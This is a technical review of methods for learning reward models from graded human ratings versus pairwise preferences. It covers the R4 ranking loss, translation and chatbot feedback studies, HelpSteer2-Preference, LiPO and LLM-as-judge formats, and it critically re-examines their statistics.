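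The reward function that produced the ratings doesn't have to minimise the older loss, by White and colleagues. Suppose a person rates two clips with true returns of 0 and 0.4 as "bad", and two with true returns of 0.6 and 1 as "good". The older loss puts the boundary halfway between the middle two, at 0.5. With *k* = 30, the clips at 0 and 1 contribute almost nothing to the loss, while those at 0.4 and 0.6 contribute 0.049 each, for a total of 0.097. If the model instead predicts 0 for both bad clips and 1 for both good ones, the loss falls to about 0.000001. Training therefore favours a reward function that gives the same return to clips whose true returns differ over the one that produced the ratings. The same happens for any positive *k*.

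Kharyal and colleagues give a different proof, in which clips settle at the midpoints or edges of their classes. The lowest and highest classes don't behave quite this way, but the conclusion still holds. In practice, the collapsed rewards give an agent no incentive to improve from 0.6 to 1.

The R4 loss allows this collapse but doesn't force it. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 also have a loss of zero, as do predictions of 4, 0, 10 and 6, which reverse the order within each class. The theorem guarantees that the true reward function is among the minimisers, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

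Ratings with more classes are more informative because they determine the order of more pairs, as long as people can use the classes without mistakes. A hundred clips form 4,950 pairs. Two classes of 50 determine the order of 2,500 of these pairs, and five classes of 20 determine 4,000.

### The guarantee is not special to this loss

A much simpler loss, the number of pairs of clips from different classes that the model puts in the wrong order, has the same set of minimisers. It is zero for exactly the reward functions in the theorem. The Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs nearly shares this property. It is always positive, but multiplying all the rewards of any function in the set by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

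The theorem is therefore a good argument against the older loss, but not for choosing R4 over other ranking losses. Kharyal and colleagues state that no objective could narrow the set further without extra assumptions, which is true of all these losses. The differences between them are practical. A plain count has no useful gradient, whereas soft ranks and Bradley–Terry do. The losses also treat mistakes differently when no model can satisfy every rating. With three classes, R4 has a loss of 2/3 if the model swaps "bad" and "middle", and 8/3 if it swaps "bad" and "good". The second mistake counts four times as much because R4 squares the difference between class numbers, which again assumes equal steps between classes.

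Another option is ordinal regression, which Afsharrad and colleagues proposed for graded preferences. *WildReward* (2026) applies a form of it to chatbot users' reactions, sorted into four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Its training loss doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced. But the model scores a new answer by calculating the expected level, with the levels numbered from 1 to 4, and this numbering treats them as evenly spaced.

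### Testing the assumptions

The theorem's assumption that soft ranks exactly equal ordinary ranks is awkward, because small changes in the returns then have no effect on the ranks, and gradient descent can't learn anything. Training works only because the assumption is false at first. The researchers point out that the theorem concerns the loss itself, which one could in principle minimise without gradients.

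To show that the assumption holds in practice, they applied the soft ranking to lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100 and got the ordinary ranks "in most cases". They used a smoothing strength of 0.065, at which a simple probability calculation gives ordinary ranks for 94% of such lists. But the experiments used a strength of 1, at which the figure is only 39%. These percentages would also change for a reward model whose returns cover a wider or narrower range.

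A second theorem allows the soft ranks to be off by up to 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. The error can exceed even these limits when returns are close together. In the first row of the earlier table, the order is right but one soft rank is off by 0.73. A reward function can thus order every clip correctly and still have a positive loss because its rewards are too small. Multiplying the returns in that row by 5 gives 0, 1 and 3, which have a loss of zero and lead to the same best policy. The guarantee therefore still holds if the model can produce large enough rewards.

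The assumption that people make no mistakes is a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues found that people often give the same clip a different score the second time they rate it. If someone rates two identical clips 4 and 5, no reward function can rank the second above the first, so the set in the theorem is empty.

Kharyal and colleagues therefore analyse noisy ratings separately. Squared error is lowest at the average, so the loss pushes each clip's soft rank towards the average rating the person would give it. If the person would rate a clip 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the target is 2. The model can still learn the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average, even when many individual ratings are wrong.

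But averaging ratings treats them as quantities. Suppose a person always calls clip A "middle", and calls clip B "good" 60% of the time and "bad" 40% of the time. With the labels coded as 0, 1 and 2, A averages 1 and B averages 1.2, so B ranks higher. Coding the labels as 0, 3 and 4 preserves their order, but A now averages 3 and B only 2.4. Which clip should rank higher depends on how the gap between "bad" and "middle" compares with the gap between "middle" and "good", and the labels don't contain that information. R4 needs only the order of the ratings if they are perfect, but if they are noisy, it again assumes equal steps between the labels.

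The researchers acknowledge that this analysis also ignores how the program draws clips. Suppose ten nearly identical clips have six "good" ratings and four "bad" ones, in a data set with ten "good" clips and 50 "bad" ones. Each draw takes one clip per class, so any given "good" clip is five times as likely to appear as any given "bad" one. The average rating that the model trains on for these clips is then about 1.76 instead of 1.2. Mistakes in the rarest classes have the most influence, since a clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw.

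### When order is not enough

Even perfect ratings may leave the best policy undecided when the environment involves chance, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Take the earlier choice between a safe policy and a gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best clip. Two reward functions give these returns:

| Returns of the worst, middle and best clip | Always the middle clip | Even gamble |
|---|---|---|
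| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Both functions order the clips in the same way, so both belong to the set in the theorem, but the first favours the gamble and the second the safe policy. (The second has a gap below 1, but multiplying its returns by 5 removes that problem without changing the choice.)

This can happen even without chance if the clips are shorter than the episodes. An episode made of two middle clips earns 2 under either function. One made of the worst clip followed by the best earns 3 under the first function and 1.2 under the second. The agent maximises its return over whole episodes, but the order of the clips doesn't determine the order of the episodes.

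The result then depends on something other than the ratings, such as the network's starting weights or the penalty on large rewards. The same happens in language models. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during an ordinary training run on preferences. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than before training. Training had traded off some prompts against others, without any data on which mattered more.

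A ranking loss also leaves the zero point of the reward undefined when all clips have the same length, which can cause the endless loops seen with VI-TAMER.

### Simulated ratings: the loss on its own

In the first experiments, the researchers changed only the loss. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained an agent on the true reward, recorded clips of its behaviour and rated the clips by dividing their true returns into classes. They used four classes for Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, four for Inverted Double Pendulum and six for Half Cheetah, with the same number of clips in each class. They then trained reward models with R4 and with the older loss, and trained a new agent on each. The table gives the average true return at the end of training over five runs. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve.

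| Task | R4 | Older loss | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

In every task, R4 did better on both measures, and one of the two differences was significant at the 0.05 level. Kharyal and colleagues report p < 0.03 for all three tasks, but the lowest p-value in their detailed results for Reacher is 0.040, which is borderline because each task was tested on two measures.

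The equal class sizes make this a cleaner test, because uneven classes are a known weakness of the older method and R4's way of drawing clips corrects for them. The difference therefore more likely comes from the loss, though it could still come from settings that suit R4 better. Kharyal and colleagues list R4's lack of class boundaries as an advantage, because there is one thing less to specify. But the older method calculates its boundaries from the data, and R4 requires choosing a smoothing strength, just as the older loss requires choosing *k*. Rose and colleagues found that the older method's results depend heavily on such choices.

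Two further tests used conditions in which the older loss might do badly. In Reacher, changing the number of classes affected the older loss considerably but made little difference to R4. In Inverted Double Pendulum, the researchers moved a share of the clips up or down by one class at random. R4 with 80% of its ratings changed did about as well as the older loss with 10% changed. However, R4 can average out mistakes of this kind, because a clip in an inner class was as likely to move up as down, which left its average rating the same. Ratings that all drift in one direction over a session would be a harder test.

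### Simulated ratings: learning while the agent trains

In the second set of experiments, the artificial rater judged new clips while the agent was learning. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the older rating method and with three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. PEBBLE, from 2021, updates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from that experience again. SURF adds artificially varied training data to this approach, and QPA collects preferences on clips close to the agent's current behaviour. The table shows the average true return at the end of training.

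| Task | R4 | Older rating method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had the highest average in five of the six tasks and was close behind the older rating method in the sixth. In the humanoid task, it was the only method that learned anything useful.

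The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker than the paper suggests. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three tasks, using a threshold of 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons. Their detailed results show this only for the humanoid. They also report significantly higher final returns in four tasks, but those p-values are much too small for five runs per method. The p-values match a calculation that uses about 50 values per method and treats several results from the same run as independent. With five values each, R4's lead over QPA in the walking task (737 against 627) has a p-value of about 0.4.

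The older rating method also did surprisingly badly with the Walker. It scored 77, compared with 633 to 798 for a Walker in Wu and colleagues' tests. Differences in the number of ratings, the number of classes or the length of training may explain the gap, but such a weak baseline makes R4's advantage hard to interpret.

Each method received the same number of labels, which favoured the methods that learn from preferences, because they got judgements on twice as many clips and each label would take a human rater longer to give. But R4 benefited from an artificial rater that sorted clips without error into between ten and 17 classes, more finely than people can with any consistency. A single rating could therefore convey up to 3.3 bits with ten classes or 4.1 with 17, compared with one bit for a preference.

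R4 also differed from the other methods in its rating schedule and choice of clips. Its online version collects more ratings early in training and fewer later. It takes a third of its clips from the 30% of recent recordings with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. From each recording it selects either a random 50-step stretch or the one with the highest predicted return. The other methods kept their own ways of choosing clips and collected ratings on a regular schedule.

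The researchers removed these additions in three tasks to test how much they contributed. In two of the tasks, R4 did about as well without either, and in general one of them was enough to maintain its performance. Using both brought small further gains. The researchers also gave the other methods R4's schedule, which left their results unchanged or made them worse. The schedule and the choice of clips therefore explain at most a small part of R4's advantage in most of the tasks tested. But the researchers didn't test how much the changeable classes contributed, so the large differences in the table could be partly due to the finer scale.

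### Better agents from less accurate rankings

Since R4 trains the reward model to rank clips, one would expect its rankings to be the most accurate. Kharyal and colleagues measured ranking accuracy with a coefficient that is 1 when the learned reward ranks recordings exactly as the true reward does and −1 when it reverses the order. R4 had the highest value for the walking Walker (0.72, then QPA at 0.65) and the Humanoid (0.63, then PEBBLE at 0.35).

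For the Cheetah it came fourth out of five, with a value of 0.60, compared with 0.88 for PEBBLE, 0.84 for SURF and 0.81 for QPA. Yet its agents ran much better than theirs. Metz and colleagues similarly found that agents with less accurate rewards sometimes outperformed others. One possible reason is that the recordings came from the agents' own training, and a good agent may soon produce many recordings of similar quality, which are harder to rank. The coefficient may also count mistakes the agent doesn't need to avoid, while the gaps it ignores may matter more.

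### Eight people, four to twelve classes

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with human ratings. They cite a review of research on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

Of the eight participants, seven each rated 159 clips of Reacher and six each rated 115 clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The researchers used a random 100 of each person's ratings. Participants chose their own scale, could extend it at any time and could skip clips they weren't sure about. For each participant, the researchers trained five reward models with each loss and one agent on each reward model.

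Hopper agents averaged a return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older loss (p = 0.0055). Reacher agents averaged −27.7 and −44.6, respectively (p = 0.0047). R4 also learned significantly faster in both tasks. Its Reacher agents did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

The participants' ratings were far less regular than an artificial rater's. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper. The classes varied widely in size, and some contained a single clip. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, perhaps because they cared about something the reward function ignores, or because they were inconsistent.

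R4 did better under these conditions, but the study can't show why. R4 automatically corrects for uneven classes, and Luu and colleagues had already improved the older method by balancing its batches. Comparing R4 with a balanced version of the older loss would show how much of the gain comes from ranking and how much from clip sampling.

The conditions also helped people rate consistently. The instructions described which behaviours were better than others. For Hopper, they listed, from worst to best, falling immediately, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row. All but one of the participants had a background in computing, and three specialised in reinforcement learning. The clips were a random sample of recordings made in advance, so participants didn't watch an agent improve, which is when standards are most likely to drift.

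The two tasks also avoid the problem of the missing zero point. Every Reacher clip was a complete episode of 50 steps, so the zero point doesn't affect the best policy. Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell. Long clips therefore tended to show better behaviour, and a model that ranks them above short ones will tend to learn the positive rewards for staying upright that this task requires.

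Participants found the work easy, rating their workload at an average of 2.05 on a standard questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. Only five people answered it, because the first three participants didn't receive it. Nobody compared pairs of clips, so the study had no preference baseline for workload or performance. White and colleagues' study of 20 people did have one, but its participants could only rate clips as "good" or "bad". Neither study shows whether people who use a scale of six or more classes train better agents than people who compare clips for the same amount of time.

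Kharyal and colleagues also left out the most direct test of whether order works better than exact numbers, which would be to train a reward model on the same human ratings with a plain regression loss, or with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from different classes. Other researchers could run this test without recruiting anyone, because the published data set contains every participant's original ratings, the clips and their true returns.

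## Ratings and comparisons of the same texts: translations and chatbot answers

Language researchers have come closer to running this test than researchers who train robots. They have asked people to both rate and compare the same texts, then trained a model on each kind of judgement.

### Two ways to judge 800 translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler wanted to use people's judgements to improve a German-to-English translation program (*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). An earlier attempt had failed with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of an online shop, and they suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this failure as a sign that noise in real feedback can prevent learning completely.

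Kreutzer and colleagues therefore measured reliability first. They took 400 sentences from TED talks, each with two translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items came up twice, to show how consistent each person was.

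The table gives the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.

| Type of judgement | Between raters | Same rater, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, normalised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

People agreed with each other about equally little whether they rated translations or compared them. They repeated their own judgments more consistently when comparing, but with only 30 raters this difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

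Normalising means subtracting a person's average from each of their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their ratings vary. If one person gives three translations 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the normalised ratings are identical. Normalising significantly improved agreement between raters. It removes differences in generosity but not drift during a session, and it treats the steps between ratings as equal. Comparisons have no similar correction because they have no scale to adjust.

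Unreliable raters seem to have been the bigger problem for ratings, while difficult items, such as two similarly bad translations, mattered more for comparisons. When the researchers kept only the most consistent raters, agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings (eight people) and 0.39 for comparisons (five people). When they instead dropped up to 30% of the items, starting with those that people disagreed about most, agreement rose to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 means very easy.

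### Which judgements improved the translations more?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model by regression on the normalised ratings, averaged over raters, and another with the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. They checked whether each model gave higher scores to new translations that needed fewer edits to match a correct one. They then trained the translation program on each reward model and measured its BLEU score, which compares its output with correct translations on a scale up to 100. Its score before this training was 27.0. They repeated everything with judgements that a program computed from the correct translations.

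| Reward model | Source of judgements | Rank correlation with quality | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | People | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Bradley–Terry on comparisons | People | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Regression on ratings | Program | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Bradley–Terry on comparisons | Program | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Regression on ratings worked better than learning from comparisons, and the researchers conclude that ratings are more useful for estimating translation quality. But the gap was at least as large when a program supplied the judgements, so human reliability can't be the main explanation. For simulated robots, however, Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked better.

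Part of the reason may be that the program computed preferences by putting the two translations' quality scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. If those scores run from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a preference of only 55%. For such a pair, a reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 and a perfect one has a loss of 0.688, so training can lower the loss only slightly. Computed scores also influenced the models trained on human judgements, because the researchers added 90,000 translations with computed scores to avoid overfitting to the few that people had judged, and drew 80% of the training batches from them. The study shows that a few hundred rated translations can help, but it isn't a clean test of ratings against comparisons.

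### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, people should usually prefer the answer with the higher rating. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers from Alpaca, a small chatbot. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise preferences from people and from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They checked whether the order of the ratings matched the preference for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5.

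| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one method gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree for about 60% of pairs (the sum of the last two rows). Most of these disagreements involve ties, and outright contradictions are much rarer. About 80% of the answers received more than 4 points out of 7, so many pairs had equal ratings. When two answers had equal ratings, people who compared them still preferred one about two-thirds of the time.

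Agreement between the ratings and the preferences is low even with ties taken into account. They match for 41% of the human pairs and 42% of GPT-3.5's, compared with the 33% and 38% expected by chance, given how often each result occurs.

Some of the disagreement between the human ratings and comparisons comes from differences between people, because one group of 13 rated the texts and another group of 13 compared them. Even among those who compared, a person matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time (with half credit when one side called a tie). Differences between people can't explain the result for GPT-3.5, which made both kinds of judgement. GPT-4, a more capable model, was also inconsistent for about half of the pairs.

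People's explanations suggest that they look for different things when rating answers than when comparing them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules. Neither answer had a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". But those who rated the answers separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5 points and the second 2, 1 and 2, because it broke more of the rules. Bansal and colleagues say that, overall, people rate denser answers higher but prefer more accurate ones when they compare. This example goes the other way, so the pattern may not be general.

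Seeing two answers together seems to matter more than whether raters respond with a number. When the researchers showed answers in pairs and asked for a score from 1 to 7 for each, the order of the scores disagreed with the order of the separate ratings for 58% of pairs, about as often as the preferences did.

### The format used for testing affects the result

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings and on its preferences. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca produced 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged the picked answers against those of an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

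| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Preferences | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Training on preferences produced much better answers according to people who compared them, but not according to people who rated them. The lead for ratings in the last column is too small to mean much. With a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, each kind of training did better when the test used the same type of feedback (47.7% against 42.0% with ratings, and 47.3% against 43.9% with comparisons).

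In another experiment, the researchers turned the ratings into preferences and trained on them with the same ranking loss as the real preferences. The resulting model still did better than the one trained on real preferences when GPT-3.5 rated the answers (46% against 42%), and worse when GPT-3.5 compared them (45% against 47.3%). Using only the order of the ratings removes the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal, but the order still comes from people or models who judged one answer at a time.

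### HelpSteer2-Preference: the same people rate and compare

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first direct comparison of regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on matched data. Their company, NVIDIA, had already published HelpSteer2, a data set of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five people had rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful.

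After rating both answers, the same people had said whether one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could say that neither answer was valid, but the researchers left those judgements out.

To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three differed by more than two points, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. A measure of agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. Much of this increase comes from choosing the most similar judgements, which guarantees more agreement.

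Ratings and preferences matched far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' study. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. One likely reason is that each person gave both kinds of judgement in one sitting and could keep them consistent. The preferences still added information, since people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

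### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating with a squared-error loss. For the preferences, the researchers compared three losses. The regular Bradley–Terry loss ignores the strength. The margin loss, from Llama 2, requires the better answer to lead by more when the preference is stronger. Their own scaled loss multiplies the regular one by the strength *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

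$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. Some examples show how the losses differ:

| Predicted lead of the preferred answer | People's judgement | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
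| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model gets the order right, but the margin loss is still high because the lead is smaller than 3. Wang and colleagues worry that this could push a model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss is largest when the model gets a clear preference backwards.

The scaled loss also treats strengths of preference as quantities. Suppose that, for many similar pairs, 60% of people find answer A slightly better and 40% find answer B much better. The regular loss puts A ahead because more people prefer it. The scaled loss counts 0.6 × 1 for A and 0.4 × 3 for B, which puts B ahead. That may be what a developer wants, but the calculation relies on "much better" being worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better".

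### Results of the matched comparison

The researchers trained each reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's chatbots. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the good answer the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench score |
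|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then regular Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley–Terry are about equally good, as long as the loss uses all the information people gave. They got the best result by training the model with regression first and then refining it with preferences. The opposite order did worse, probably because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. Their best model's scores ran from about −33 to 3, so a regression that starts from such scores has large errors at first when predicting ratings from 0 to 4.

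These differences are small given that a score near 93 on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which makes small leads less reliable. They later learned that 42 prompts in their data resembled ones in RewardBench. Without these prompts, the combined model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7, only slightly above the 93.0 for regression.

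Cleaning the data had a similar effect to changing the loss. When the researchers kept the 10% of pairs with widely differing judgements, the combined model's score fell to 92.7. When they also used every judgement instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

To test whether the preferences were necessary, they turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used these for the second stage of training. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Another test used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

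| Data for DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Preferences derived from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |
| No further training | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |

Real preferences did clearly better on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, where a version of GPT-4 compares the chatbot's answers with those of another model. There was almost no difference on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores single answers out of 10. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, since comparisons helped mainly in tests that use comparisons. The pattern could also have other causes, because MT-Bench has just 80 conversations and the researchers used it to decide which version of each chatbot to report.

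After a final adjustment that exaggerated the changes from the second stage, the combined reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. A chatbot trained on it scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both scored about 79. Several generations of chatbots have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting lesson from the data set is that a regression model's score is meaningful on its own, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Bradley–Terry scores can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt.

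### Treating grades as probabilities

Later research has looked for a less arbitrary way to use graded preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each grade as the share of people who would prefer the first answer. "Better" counts as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75, "the same" as 0.5, and so on. If *z* is this number, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -z \log P(1 \succ 2) - (1-z)\log P(2 \succ 1)$$

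If the only possible values are 0 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. One suggestion is to tell annotators directly that rating an answer "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer it.

The researchers argue that using more grades reduces random variation in the labels. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer 1. If annotators can only say "better" or "worse", the label is 1 for 80% of them and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. If they can also call a tie, the labels could be 1 for 60% and 0.5 for 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The researchers prove that, as long as the average stays right, using more than two grades never makes a reward model more prone to fitting noise than using two.

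The test used two small models, with labels from a larger reward model rather than from people. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench.

| Possible labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Also "the same" | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. But in a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, replacing a quarter to three-quarters of them with tied pairs had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. A model trained only on ties did no better than guessing, because it can fit all of them by giving every answer the same score.

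In these experiments the labels have the right average by design. People's grades may not, because "slightly better" can mean that the difference is small or that people disagree about which answer is better. Nearly everyone may prefer the same answer but call it only slightly better, as with the spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example. Coding that judgement as 0.75 understates how many people agree. NVIDIA's annotators had to choose "slightly better" in both cases, whether the difference was "minor or a matter of personal preference".

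Afsharrad and colleagues object to hand-picked margins because someone has to choose the numbers again whenever the grades change. The same objection applies to fixed probabilities and to the weights in the scaled loss. Besides ordinal regression, they test an "all-threshold" loss, which also learns the cut-offs between grades. It adds a penalty for each cut-off according to how far the prediction lies on the wrong side of it. Suppose "better" begins at a lead of 1 and "much better" at a lead of 4. If a person says "much better", these two cut-offs add 2.4 to the loss for a predicted lead of 2, and 5.3 for a predicted lead of 0. Larger mistakes therefore increase the loss more, without anyone having to decide in advance how far apart the grades are.

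Afsharrad and colleagues report that, across tests of chat, reasoning and safety, their losses matched or beat the margin, scaled and fixed-probability versions. This supports learning the cut-offs, although the hand-picked numbers were sometimes just as good.

### LiPO: comparing losses on the same lists

R4 has not been tested with different losses on the same labels, but language models have. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) had a model write eight answers to each prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences compared every pair of answers, and each answer's label was its average probability of winning. They then trained the language model on these labels with several losses.

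As in DPO, there was no separate reward model at this stage. The score of an answer depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it:

$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and β was 0.05. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model, preferred the resulting answers to reference texts.

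| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on each label | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Bradley–Terry on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce on whole rankings | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Losses that compare answers did far better than those that fit each label separately, again partly because of the zero point. The labels average 0.5, and the squared error for an answer with that label is zero only if its score is also 0.5. With β = 0.05, the model would have to become about 22,000 times more likely to write that answer, which is impossible for typical answers because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss instead gives a label of 0.5 a target score of 0, which means no change in the answer's probability. It did better than squared error but was still 18 to 19 points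 behind Bradley–Terry, so the wrong zero point explains only some of the gap.

The best loss was not purely ordinal. LiPO-λ uses the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair but gives each pair a weight:

$$\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is an answer's label, and τ is its current position when the model ranks the list by its own scores. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with very different labels, and the second to pairs that involve the top of the list. An ordinary ranking loss treats a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the answers hold the same positions in both lists, LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst answers about 50 times as much weight in the first list. The sizes of the labels affect how much each pair matters, but the model does not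 have to reproduce them.

LiPO-λ's advantage over Bradley–Terry is clear for dialogue but within the margin of error for summaries. People comparing three summaries chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, Bradley–Terry's 19% and Plackett–Luce's 16%. When the same people rated the summaries from 1 to 5, the averages were much closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 respectively.

The researchers also tried rankings made directly by people, with three answers per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference texts and Bradley–Terry 25.5%, a difference of only two or three answers on the 155 test prompts. As in Katkuri and colleagues' robot experiments, Plackett–Luce had no advantage over splitting the rankings into pairs.

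### Should a model judge one answer or two?

Developers now often use language models as judges, and must choose whether the judge rates answers or compares them. According to earlier work summarised in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), model judges agree better with people when they compare two answers, because each answer gives a reference point for the other. But the verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so developers often ask twice with the order reversed. A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the result of a skipped pair can't be safely inferred from the others. Comparing every pair among eight answers in both orders takes 56 requests, while scoring each answer once takes eight.

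The strongest evidence for single scores comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether irrelevant features distract a judge. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chatbot answers to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. Four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then judged each pair again. On average, the rewritten answer now won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

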